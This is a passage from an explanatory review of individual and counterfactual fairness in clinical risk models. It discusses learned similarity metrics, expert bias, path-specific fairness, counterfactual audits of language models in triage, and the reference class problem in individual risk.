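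Jung and colleagues tried this with 43 people and the COMPAS data on reoffending. The participants varied greatly in what they considered fair and in how much their answers conflicted with accurate prediction. Most of the conflict came from a small fraction of the answers. Variation on this scale is a problem for Ilvento's main method, which needs experts who agree. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) also used human judgements of the risk of reoffending to test several metric-learning algorithms. It suggests that ratings of one person at a time may be easier to obtain than comparisons, because people have often made such ratings already. Hospitals have many of them, such as the urgency categories that nurses assign in emergency departments, but any errors in these ratings would carry over into the metric.

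### Olson and colleagues' algorithm

Olson and colleagues, who oppose group adjustments in personalised medicine, propose to learn the metric entirely from comparisons of three patients at a time. An expert looks at one patient's chest X-ray and decides which of two others shows more similar evidence of pneumonia. The expert gives no numerical distances and is allowed to make mistakes.

The algorithm assumes that the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance. With two measurements, if two patients differ by u on the first and v on the second, the squared distance between them is

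d² = w₁u² + w₂v² + 2w₁₂uv

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each measurement counts, and w₁₂ determines how the differences combine. For example, the upper and lower readings of blood pressure tend to rise together, so we might set w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁₂ = −0.5. If patient j is one unit above patient i on both readings, the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If patient k is one unit above i on the upper reading and one unit below on the lower reading, which is a more unusual difference, the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With more measurements, the formula has a squared term for each one and a combined term for each pair. The table of all the weights is called K.

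To allow for mistakes, Olson and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank items from the results of paired comparisons. The probability that an expert judges i to be more like j than k is

P(j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d²(i, k) − d²(i, j)))

In the example, this is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), so the expert has an 88% chance of choosing the nearer patient, j, and a 12% chance of choosing k. If j and k were equally distant, each would have a 50% chance of being chosen.

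This model uses only the difference between the squared distances, so squared distances of 101 and 103 would also give 88%. But j and k would then be almost equally far from i, and a real expert might well be unable to tell which is closer.

The model also sets the scale of the metric according to how consistently experts answer. If every distance doubled, the squared distances in the example would be 4 and 12, and the expert would choose j more than 99.9% of the time. The model therefore assigns longer distances when experts rarely contradict each other, which permits larger differences in treatment. But the consistency of experts' answers doesn't determine how differently a clinic may treat two patients, so someone would still have to choose the multiplier in the Lipschitz condition.

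The algorithm searches for the K that makes the experts' answers most probable. It assumes that only a few combinations of measurements matter, so it can write K as AAᵀ, where A is a smaller table with one row per measurement and one column per combination. With 20 measurements and three combinations, A has 60 entries. The search uses gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts every entry of A slightly to make the answers more probable. This can be slow or fail if the first guess is poor, but Olson and colleagues prove that it works quickly near the right answer.

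The first stage, spectral initialisation, finds a good enough starting point. For each patient i, it treats every answer as a match between two other patients, won by the one judged more distant from i. An existing method, Rank Centrality, constructs a random walk among the patients that tends to move from losers to winners. The walk spends more time on patients far from i, and the logarithm of the share of time it spends on each patient gives that patient's squared distance from i, up to a constant. Repeating this for every i gives a rough table of distances between all the patients. The stage then computes a starting value for A from this table, using eigenvectors to pick out the combinations of measurements that best explain the distances.

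Olson and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in K after T steps of gradient descent is at most a constant times

e^−T + 1/n

where n is the number of patients. The first term soon becomes negligible, so the number of patients limits the accuracy. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified and treats the number of measurements, p, as fixed. For gradient descent, Olson and colleagues also allow p to grow, provided that p⁴ remains small relative to n. With 20 measurements, p⁴ is 160,000. For a clinic with a few hundred patients to compare, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

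### A quarter of a million questions

The theory assumes that experts answer a constant share of all possible questions, which is one half in the experiments. With 100 patients, there are 100 choices for patient i and 4,851 pairs of others to compare with i. That makes 485,100 possible questions, half of which is about 243,000. (Olson and colleagues' definition counts "j or k" and "k or j" as separate questions, which doubles both counts.) An expert taking ten seconds over each would need about 670 hours, or 17 working weeks. Doubling the number of patients would halve the 1/n term but multiply the number of questions by about eight.

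A smaller share would be far more practical, since asking 1% of the questions would take about 4,900 answers. The theorem holds for any constant share, although a smaller one may give a less accurate metric. Olson and colleagues report no experiments with a share below one half.

These experiments used simulated expert answers, not answers from clinicians. For each dataset, the researchers generated a random metric, treated it as the true one, and used the Bradley-Terry model to simulate an expert's answers from it. Nine of the 14 datasets were synthetic, each with 120 people and 20 measurements. The other five contained real data on employment, moving house, credit-card default, crime and diabetes. The diabetes data had 21 variables, such as body mass index, smoking and income, which the researchers condensed into 20 measurements. The estimated metric quickly approached the random one in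 every case.

Olson and colleagues then trained neural networks to be fair according to the estimated metric and checked the networks against the true metric in two ways. In the first check, they replaced each person with a similar person for whom the model does worse, and calculated by what factor the model's error grew on average. A factor close to 1 means the error hardly grew. For diabetes, the result was 1.0009 with the estimated metric and 0.9995 with the true one, and the two results agreed to within 1% on 13 of the 14 datasets.

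The second check tests the Lipschitz condition by finding the pair of people whose predictions differ most in proportion to the distance between them. The results for diabetes were again close, at 2.42 and 2.52. But for credit-card default they were 2.47 and 0.95, and on one synthetic dataset they were 13.6 and 26.1, so the worst violation was nearly twice as bad as it appeared under the estimated metric. Olson and colleagues prefer the first check because a single pair determines the second, and a tiny error in a short distance can change the result a lot. They are right that the second check is unstable, but individual fairness is supposed to protect every pair, and the average can be close to 1 even when the people in a few pairs are treated very differently.

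The experiments are good evidence that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed form from answers of the assumed kind. It is an open question whether clinicians' answers are of that kind. Even perfect answers could not make up for missing data. Any Mahalanobis distance between Anna and Beth based on the five facts that their clinic's model uses would be 0, however different an expert judged them to be.

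### Mistakes that experts share

Fleisher argues that asking more experts cancels out only their random errors and leaves any bias they share in place. This is a problem for researchers who learn metrics from people, because they often hope that errors will cancel out if enough people answer.

Suppose clinicians tend to blame breathlessness in obese patients on their weight. Patient i is obese and has heart failure, patient j is thin and has heart failure, and patient k is obese with a healthy heart. The correct squared distances from i are 1 to j and 3 to k, but the clinicians perceive them as 3 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each clinician has an 88% chance of answering that i is more like k than j. Asking more clinicians gives the algorithm stronger evidence for the wrong answer. The majority is right about 4% of the time when three clinicians vote and less than 0.1% of the time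 when eleven vote.

Ilvento requires an expert without explicit biases, but Fleisher points to decades of psychological research on biases that people are unaware of. Psychologists still debate how common and how important such biases are. Some suspect that study participants have ordinary prejudices they won't admit to. Fleisher replies that concealed prejudices would distort a metric just as much.

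One response is that ethics has to rely on human judgement. Moral philosophers also start from intuitions about cases, but they revise intuitions that conflict with well-supported principles. Fleisher accepts this and recommends checking a learned metric in a similar way, particularly with group fairness criteria. If a metric placed obese patients with heart failure close to healthy patients, a model trained to respect it would probably miss many diagnoses of heart failure in obese patients. Comparing the model's sensitivity between obese and thin patients could reveal the problem.

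That check works only if the records correctly show who had heart failure. If the clinicians who supplied the comparisons also made the diagnoses, the records may contain the same mistakes as the comparisons, and sensitivity could look equal across groups when it isn't. A hospital can often check diagnoses with an independent test, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart for every breathless patient in a sample. No such test exists for judgements about which of two patients has the greater need or should have priority.

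### Metrics learned from outcomes

Developers could use a second predictive model instead of experts to weight the characteristics, giving more weight to those that better predict the outcome. Kim and Dubin's weighted cosine similarity works this way. Eva raises two objections to using such a metric to test fairness.

The first problem is a regress. The second model is also a predictive algorithm, so it too might be unfair. Testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, which would need a third model, and so on. Developers could test the second model by some other standard, but Eva finds it strange to exempt it from a condition that is supposed to apply to every predictive algorithm. If they don't test it, they have to trust it blindly.

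This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks every fair algorithm must meet the Lipschitz condition. It is less serious for someone who, like Fleisher, uses the condition as one tool among several, because they can check the second model in a different way. But they must then rely on that check for much of their assurance, and it can fail. For instance, a second model that predicted the cost of care could be well calibrated for cost in every group and still produce a metric that compares patients by cost instead of illness.

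Eva's other objection is that several models can be equally accurate and still produce very different metrics, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Suppose one model predicts kidney failure mainly from age and blood pressure, and another predicts it equally well from blood tests. Two patients of the same age and blood pressure but with different test results might be 0.02 apart under the first model and 0.30 apart under the second, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either distance.

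Dwork and colleagues suggested that people might have a say in how they are compared with others, so perhaps each patient could choose among the candidate metrics. Eva replies that many patients would have no preference and others might choose badly. For example, a patient from an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might pick a metric that is insensitive to racial bias, but that choice would not make biased treatment fair. Eva also doubts that experts could choose among the candidate metrics in a principled way.

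Ilvento's point about underestimates suggests another reply, which is to use the smallest distance that any of the accurate models gives. A rule that satisfied the condition at 0.02 would also satisfy it at 0.30, so nobody would need to know which model was right. But the clinic could then hardly use the blood tests to distinguish these two patients, even if only one of them needed treatment. With many candidate models, most of the distances might shrink towards 0, and the clinic would have to treat nearly everyone alike.

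### Trials on patient records

Few researchers have tried any of this in medicine. In *Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) searched four databases for work published between 2013 and November 2024. From about 2,500 articles, they found 32 on individual fairness, in which they included counterfactual fairness. Six of the 32 used learned distance metrics, and six concerned healthcare.

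Six is a generous count of healthcare studies on individual fairness. Two of the articles are conceptual, one on clinical trials and one on what clinicians expect a prediction to mean. A third, by Jun and colleagues, links patients' social circumstances to deaths within 30 days of infection with a resistant bacterium, but is not presented as a study of individual fairness. Zhou and colleagues estimate the age of fetal brains from scans, using a penalty that keeps predictions consistent for common and rare ages. By Anderson and Visweswaran's descriptions, none of the six involved learning a similarity metric from clinicians' answers.

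Another of the six, by Cheng and colleagues (2021), is about child welfare. They interviewed 12 people about fairness in systems that predict child maltreatment, and many were sceptical of individual fairness. One participant said, "I think it's tricky to compare things this way". More favoured group fairness, although they disagreed about which group measure to use. Twelve interviews outside medicine cannot settle how clinicians would respond. But Ilvento, and Olson and colleagues, are optimistic about comparisons partly because they are used in other fields, such as computer vision, and judging whether a family is treated fairly is much harder than judging which of two photographs looks more like a third.

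The remaining article, by Rahman and Purushotham (2022), belongs to a small group of studies on survival analysis. In such studies, the time until death or another event is often unknown because the patient left the study or it ended first, which statisticians call censoring. The Cox model, the standard method, gives each patient a hazard h, which is higher for patients likely to have the event sooner. Keya and colleagues (2021) measured individual unfairness in such models by adding up, over all pairs of patients x and y,

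max(0, |h(x) − h(y)| − γ × distance between x and y)

The sum is 0 if the hazards satisfy the Lipschitz condition with the multiplier γ. Developers can use this sum as a penalty when training a model. Rahman and Purushotham changed the measure to account for patients' observed survival times and censoring.

Hu and Chen (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, compared both penalties on three patient datasets, with γ set at 0.01. The results below for ordinary Cox models show individual unfairness by Keya and colleagues' measure, with the concordance index in brackets. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk had the event first.

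| Data | No penalty | Keya and colleagues' penalty | Rahman and Purushotham's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,874 residents of one American county, aged 50 or over | 1.88 (0.803) | 0.45 (0.794) | 1.09 (0.803) |
| 9,105 severely ill hospital patients | 0.21 (0.603) | 0.04 (0.588) | 0.18 (0.602) |
| 4,024 women with breast cancer | 0.61 (0.741) | 0.20 (0.714) | 0.37 (0.735) |

Keya and colleagues' penalty reduced unfairness by 68% to 82% and lowered concordance by 0.01 to 0.03. Rahman and Purushotham's penalty reduced unfairness less but preserved accuracy better. The comparison favours Keya and colleagues because it uses their own measure of unfairness.

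Hu and Chen doubt that these reductions mean much. Both penalties only encourage the model's output to change smoothly as patients' data change. Keya and colleagues' measure ignores what happened to the patients, so a smooth model that was wrong about everyone could score perfectly. The measure also depends on the scale of the hazards. Suppose two patients have hazards of e⁰ and e¹, or 1 and 2.72, a difference of 1.72. If a developer halves all the model's weights, the hazards become 1 and 1.65, and the difference falls to 0.65. The model looks much fairer, although it ranks patients in the same order and no pair has become more alike relative to the others.

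Hu and Chen's method indirectly supports this criticism. It trains a model to do well for whichever sizeable part of the population the model serves worst, without using a measure of similarity. With ordinary Cox models, it scored 0.28, 0.04 and 0.08 on Keya and colleagues' measure, as low as or lower than the scores from the penalty designed to improve that measure. Because the score can fall this far when the method ignores similarity, a low score is weak evidence that similar patients get similar predictions.

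The distance in these experiments was also the straight-line distance between patients' recorded data, with no expert judgement about which differences matter. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fair Predictions* that a young, obese person and an old, fit person may have a similar risk of stroke, which such a distance can miss because the two look very different on paper. They conclude that people have to define similarity for each context, and note that different definitions can introduce their own biases. For their study of cardiovascular risk, they instead chose a group measure, which estimates how often a model correctly ranks a patient from one group above a patient from another group who has the event later.

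## Comparing a patient with the same patient in another group

Counterfactual fairness defines similarity without asking anyone to rate pairs of patients. It compares each patient with a hypothetical version of the same patient who belongs to another group. A model is counterfactually fair to a woman if it would have given her the same risk score had she been a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced the definition, which in the notation used for the group criteria is

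P(S(a) = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S(a′) = s | X = x, A = a), for every score s and every other group a′

X is the patient's recorded data, A is the patient's group, and S(a′) is the score the patient would have had in group a′. Both sides of the formula refer to the same patient, whose actual group is a. The formula uses probabilities because a patient's record is seldom enough to determine exactly what would have been different.

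### What changes along with the label

Developers need a causal model to work out what would have been different if a patient had belonged to another group. The model consists of the recorded variables, a set U of unrecorded background factors that nothing else in the model causes, and equations that describe how each recorded variable depends on its causes. For example, sex might affect a patient's hormone levels or how soon a doctor investigates chest pain.

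Take haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and suppose that it averages 135 grams per litre in women and 150 in men. A simple equation is

haemoglobin = 135 + 15 × (1 if male, 0 if female) + U

where U covers diet, blood loss and everything else. For a woman with a haemoglobin of 125, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer her background factors from her record. Here U is −10.
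2. Set her sex to male and leave U alone.
3. Recalculate everything that sex affects. Her haemoglobin becomes 140, and the clinic's model then scores this new record.

Many researchers take a shortcut and change only the label, which would produce a man with a haemoglobin of 125. The two methods can give opposite verdicts on the same rule:

| Rule for flagging anaemia | The woman, at 125 | Relabelled as a man, at 125 | Her male counterpart, at 140 |
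|---|---|---|---|
| Below 130 for everyone | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| More than 20 below the average for the patient's sex | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |

When only the patient's sex label is changed, the rule that ignores sex looks fair and the rule that uses it looks unfair, but counterfactual fairness gives the opposite result for both. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result about car insurance. If people of one race prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than others, a price based on colour alone is unfair to them, whereas a simple model that uses both colour and race can cancel out the effect of race.

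Castelnovo and colleagues also warn that flipping an attribute does not generally produce a valid counterfactual, but medical researchers sometimes call both methods counterfactual. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* (Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues, 2025) studied 173,856 visits to an emergency department. Its "counterfactual analysis" changed women to men, Black and Hispanic patients to White, and uninsured patients to insured. It left the model's other inputs unchanged, including whether a patient had a primary care doctor, which insurance may well affect.

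The model still missed about 21% of long waits after each change. This figure is an average, and Kusner and colleagues point out that the average effect can be zero even when there is strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half.

### A metric for one kind of pair

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) explains how counterfactual fairness can be read as individual fairness with a similarity metric that puts a patient at distance 0 from any counterpart in another group with the same background factors. The Lipschitz condition then requires equal scores for the woman with a haemoglobin of 125 and the man with 140.

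Counterfactual fairness does not limit how differently a model can score two different patients. A model could give very different scores to two women with values of 125 and 124 and still be counterfactually fair, as long as it gave each woman's male counterpart the same score as her. The two-hospital example also meets the criterion if a patient's group affects neither their risk nor which hospital they attend. Changing a patient's group would then not change whether they are treated, but the high-risk patients at hospital B would still go untreated.

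Counterfactual fairness can also imply statistical parity, or demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues prove that it does when the background factors behind a score can be calculated exactly from the record and the score depends on nothing else that varies with the group. For example, the haemoglobin rule that takes account of sex flags equal shares of women and men under the model's assumption that U has the same distribution in both sexes. Researchers disagree about how closely the two criteria are related in general, as the title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) suggests.

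The largest practical difficulty is that data cannot confirm the equations. Suppose the equation for men were 150 − U instead of 150 + U. If every value of U is as likely as its negative, both equations predict the same distribution of haemoglobin levels among men. But under the new equation, the woman with 125 would have had 160 as a man. A doctor would find that absurd, but the objection has to come from medical knowledge, because nobody can observe the same person as both a woman and a man. Kusner and colleagues accept that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even data from experiments, and regard such models as provisional conjectures.

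Stronger assumptions allow counterfactually fair models to predict more accurately. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 American law students. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used all the data and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. It was 0.929 for a counterfactually fair model based on an unobserved trait called "knowledge", and 0.918 for a counterfactually fair model that made stronger assumptions about how race and sex affect earlier grades and test scores.

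### A trial on hospital records

Pfohl and colleagues brought the idea to clinical risk prediction. They changed the criterion, because a patient's group may affect the outcome as well as the record. Their version requires equal scores only when the patient's outcome would be the same in both groups:

P(S(a) = s | X = x, Y(a) = y, A = a) = P(S(a′) = s | X = x, Y(a′) = y, A = a)

Y(a′) is the outcome the patient would have had in group a′. This is an individual counterpart of equalised odds.

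Pfohl and colleagues used data from 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospitals. They predicted whether a patient would stay for at least seven days (20.1% did) or die in hospital (2.3% did), using what was on file by the end of the first day. They tested both predictions for fairness by ethnicity, sex and age.

With 368,117 possible items in a record, nobody could write the causal equations by hand. Pfohl and colleagues assumed that background factors and group together produce both the record and the outcome, and trained a neural network, a variational autoencoder, to learn the rest. It compresses a patient's record into a set of numbers that stand for U, then generates the record and outcome that the same numbers would produce in another group. The researchers trained the risk model on real and simulated patients, with a penalty for differences between a patient's score and the counterpart's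 when their outcomes matched. These are the results for ethnicity:

| Model | Long stay: AUROC | Long stay: precision-recall area | Death: AUROC | Death: precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.851 | 0.582 | 0.893 | 0.267 |
| Fairness method, penalty set to zero | 0.843 | 0.560 | 0.859 | 0.193 |
| Fairness method, strongest penalty | 0.843 | 0.563 | 0.800 | 0.194 |

The strongest penalty almost eliminated the differences between patients and their counterparts. It reduced accuracy very little when predicting long stays, but the loss was severe when predicting deaths, and much of that loss was already present when the penalty's weight was zero.

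Without the penalty, changing a Black patient's group to any other lowered the average predicted chance of a long stay. The penalty greatly reduced this effect. But the counterparts in this test came from the same neural network the researchers had used in training. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the network may match the data yet differ arbitrarily from the real causes, so a model that looks fair in the simulation may be unfair to actual patients.

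### The patient who could not exist

Liu and colleagues doubt that the comparison makes sense in medicine. A job application may still describe a plausible person if only the applicant's sex is changed from female to male. Changing only a patient's sex ignores the biological differences between the sexes, and may produce what they call a "phantom" who is unlikely to exist.

As stated, this objection applies to flipping the label. Liu and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as holding all other variables unchanged, but Kusner and colleagues' definition requires recalculating everything that sex affects. The man with a haemoglobin of 140 is ordinary.

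The causal version has a related problem, because some patients have no realistic counterpart in another group. No equation can determine what ovarian tumour one of ADNEX's patients would have had as a man. In Pfohl and colleagues' tests by age, the network had to model an 80-year-old with decades of medical history as someone under 30. Even when the counterpart could exist, their risk of disease may differ from the patient's, and equal scores would then be wrong for at least one of them.

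### Blocking only the unfair paths

The usual reply is that a protected attribute can affect a prediction along several causal paths, and that fairness requires blocking only the unfair ones. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. They do not consider that effect of sex unfair. They call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person's sex been different along the unfair paths only. If every path counts as unfair, this definition becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness (*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, 2022).

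Chiappa and Gillam correct the affected data instead of discarding them. Suppose nurses record women's pain as 2 points lower than men's for the same pain. A woman with a recorded score of 5 would enter the model with a 7, so the model would still use what the nurse learned about her. Her haemoglobin would stay as measured, because that measurement is accurate.

Two invented cases show when this refinement matters. In the first, a disease affects 4% of men and 1% of women who are otherwise alike, and hormones explain the entire difference. A clinic tests everyone with a risk of 3% or more. Full counterfactual fairness requires a man and his female counterpart to have the same score. With equal numbers of women and men, the best single score is 2.5%, so the clinic would test nobody and miss 40 cases in every 1,000 men. If the path through hormones counts as fair, the scores stay at 4% and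 1%, and the clinic tests the men.

Flipping the sex label is a meaningless test here. A model that uses sex fails because its scores change, while a model that instead uses hormone levels that distinguish the sexes equally well passes, even though each patient gets the same score from both models.

In the other case, sex affects only access to testing. Among patients with a certain kind of chest pain, 20% of both women and men have narrowed arteries. A scan is abnormal in 20% of patients. Of these, 60% have narrowed arteries, compared with 10% of patients whose scan is normal. Doctors scan all the men but only half of the women, chosen regardless of risk. The model gives a risk of 60% after an abnormal scan, 10% after a normal one and 20% without a scan. These scores are calibrated in both sexes. But if the clinic treats patients whose score is 30% or more, sensitivity is 60% in men and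 30% in women.

Relabelling an unscanned woman as a man leaves her score at 20%, so the model passes. But this compares her with an unscanned man, and the clinic has none, so he is the kind of phantom that Liu and colleagues describe. The causal version gives her male counterpart a scan, so his score would be 60% or 10%, and the model fails. Full counterfactual fairness detects the fault here without separating fair paths from unfair ones, because sex influences only who gets a scan.

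The fault is as hard to correct as it was at hospital B. With the existing data, the simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to ignore everyone's scans and treat nobody. But scanning the other women would remove the unfair path itself.

### Who decides which paths are unfair

In real cases, someone usually has to decide which causal paths are fair and which are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, treat this choice as a "domain specific issue", and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes it as a matter for institutions. A hospital could therefore be left to judge which of its own practices count as unfair.

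Researchers disagree about which causal paths from a protected attribute are unfair. *SPARC* (2024) treats the direct path to a prediction as unfair but allows paths through other variables, because some diseases occur mainly in one sex. *FairCauseSyn* (2025), which analyses heart failure records, classifies the path from sex through clinical measurements to survival as indirect discrimination. The same difference between a woman's and a man's test results could therefore be legitimate under one method and discriminatory under the other.

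Clinical experts can help identify the causal links between variables, but knowing that a link exists does not settle whether it is unfair. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) asked experts to draw these links for heart-failure data, then used their diagram to judge algorithms that try to discover such links automatically.

As with adjusting a similarity metric, the choice also depends on whether injustice has made patients ill or only distorted their records. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), a review, describes patients from ethnic minorities who faced a higher risk of death because they had worse chronic health, more severe illness and more urgent admissions. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to the time between admission to intensive care and death. Causal paths through illness should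 stay open even if poverty or poor earlier care explains part of the difference, because the illness is real.

A pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, can read too high in patients with dark skin, so correcting its readings would make a model more accurate. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) applies path analysis to decisions that rely on these devices.

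### The same case with a different description

Large language models take written text, so researchers can test them by editing a phrase in a case description. Most such studies change the patient's group and keep the symptoms fixed. Omar and colleagues published the largest early example in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Each case came in 32 versions that differed only in details such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation.

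The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, reports a six- to sevenfold excess of mental-health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients. Changing the instructions reduced bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o.

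The result for income is strong evidence of bias, because a patient's earnings do not affect whether a given set of symptoms warrants a scan. The result for homelessness is less clear, because a doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital if they have nowhere else to recover.

When an attribute is medically relevant, the same symptoms can justify different answers, just as the same positive test result means a higher risk in a group where the disease is more common. So a different answer for the other group is not by itself evidence of bias.

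Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, tried to avoid this problem by having clinicians write 50 cases, across 44 specialties, in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnostic approach. Four models, all since superseded, listed the five most likely diagnoses for a female and a male version of each case. The two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. The average overlap corresponded to a difference of about one diagnosis or fewer.

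Some of these differences may be legitimate, because the fourth or fifth diagnosis may not be equally likely in both sexes, even when the diagnostic approach is the same. Others may be due to chance, because language models generate words partly at random. When Tsintsiper and colleagues increased this randomness, the overlap for ChatGPT's lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50. Comparing two sets of lists for the same sex would show how much the lists differ by chance alone.

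In another experiment, the models had to guess the sex of patients whose descriptions did not mention it. They labelled every psychiatric case female and every cardiology case male. Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that this reflects stereotypes, because common psychiatric disorders are only 1.5 to 2 times as frequent in women as in men. But if two thirds of such patients are women, a forecaster who has to choose one answer will be right most often by always answering "female". The differences between the lists of diagnoses are more relevant to patients' care.

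In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the urgency of 352 children's emergency visits on a five-level scale. They first checked for random variation and excluded one model whose ratings changed when they repeated the same case. They then added one phrase at a time about the child's background, which they had told the models to ignore. Phrases about race or language changed the rating in fewer than 5% of tests for the steadiest model and in 72% for the least steady, whose ratings usually moved by more than one level. Neither larger size nor medical training reliably made models steadier.

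These figures compare a case with an added phrase to one without, so they include the effect of adding any phrase at all. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, stating that the family spoke English changed 19% of ratings, and stating that they needed an interpreter changed 26%. The direction of the changes is more informative, as the model rated 5% of children as more urgent after the phrase about English and 17% after the phrase about an interpreter. The more urgent ratings after the interpreter phrase might still be defensible caution, since it is harder to take a medical history through an interpreter.

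Other studies suggest that the pattern depends on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested less need for pain medication in women and more transfers for uninsured patients. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the pronouns in about 69,000 test items and found that GPT-4.1's written reasoning shifted in some cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that researchers should measure stability under such changes separately from accuracy, because a model can have one without the other.

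A model could also pass these tests by ignoring every detail added to a case, so Aljohani and colleagues added real warning signs too. Their steadiest model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained on triage cases, raised the urgency rating for every child described as having a seizure on arrival, compared with 86% of them for the original version.

That training used urgency levels assigned by nurses, and Aljohani and colleagues cite studies in which such levels differed by race, language and insurance. If nurses ask some families fewer questions, those children's notes will contain fewer warning signs. A model could then underrate the children's urgency whatever label a researcher added, and the test would not detect the error.

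## Why one patient's predicted risk cannot be checked

Ruth is 63, and her clinic's model puts her risk of a heart attack within ten years at 12%. A heart attack in that time would not prove the score too low, because 12 of every 100 patients with a correct score of 12% have one. Ten years without one would not prove the score right either. If another model had put her risk at 30%, a heart attack would be 2.5 times as likely under the 30% score as under the 12% score, and no heart attack would be about 1.3 times as likely under the 12% score, so neither outcome would do much to show which model was better. A single outcome can refute a score only if the score was exactly 0% or 100%.

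Putting a margin of error around a single case does not help. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses an argument that critics of tools for predicting violence made using a card game. The player wins unless the dealt card is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. The critics calculated a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid replies that the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100%, so the interval does not usefully describe it. The 75% chance comes from the pack, which has 39 winning cards out of 52 however often anyone plays. A clinic has no equivalent count for Ruth, so it has to estimate her risk from other patients, and someone has to decide which ones.

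### Narrower classes, fewer patients

The patients whose outcomes a clinic uses to estimate one person's risk form a reference class. John Venn wrote about the difficulty of choosing such a class in the 19th century, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. Ruth belongs to many classes at once. Here are three from an invented set of records, each contained in the one above it:

| Reference class | Patients | Heart attacks | Observed risk | Standard error | 95% interval |
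|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in their sixties | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% | 0.3 points | 11% to 13% |
| Those who also smoke and have diabetes | 400 | 88 | 22% | 2.1 points | 18% to 26% |
| Those who also exercise daily and have low cholesterol | 25 | 2 | 8% | 5.4 points | 2% to 25% |

If the clinic offers a preventive drug at a risk of 15% or higher, Ruth would qualify based on the second class but not the first. The third class describes her best, but its interval extends well above and below 15%.

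The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Here that would probably be the 400 women, but there is no set standard for how reliable the statistics must be. There may also be several equally narrow classes. The clinic could instead have chosen women in their sixties whose parents both lived past 90, and found a much lower rate.

Sometimes neither class contains the other. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Similarly, an anaesthetist could estimate a patient's risk of nausea after an operation the patient has not had before, using either the patient's earlier operations or other people who have had this one. Both rates are relevant, and combining them requires further assumptions.

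A regression model makes better use of the records, because it also learns from patients who share only some of Ruth's characteristics. But its developers still have to choose the predictors, and a different choice puts her in a different class. Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid methods can give the same person very different risks. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem arises under every major interpretation of probability. Bayesians, who update prior beliefs in the light of evidence, face a similar problem in choosing those beliefs.

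People easily mistake a statistic about a group for a fact about one person. When Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 about her preventive double mastectomy, she said her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and added that the risk differs from woman to woman. Dawid thinks the figure came from a genetic testing company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

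### Whether a patient has a true risk

The earlier examples of the two hospitals and of groups P and Q gave every patient a true risk, but outcome data cannot establish that real patients have one. If 120 of 1,000 people with identical records have a heart attack, each person may have had a 12% risk, or 120 may have been certain to have a heart attack and the other 880 certain not to. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) make the same point about rain in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, and conclude that no amount of data on outcomes alone can distinguish the two situations.

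Dawid reviews the main theories of probability, which have different consequences for individual fairness. On the frequency theory, a probability is the rate at which something happens in a long series of similar cases. Ruth's own risk is then meaningful only if she matches the other patients in the series in every relevant respect, which is hard to believe of any patient. Someone who accepts this theory can still ask for fairness to Ruth, but has to say which group of patients the clinic should compare her with.

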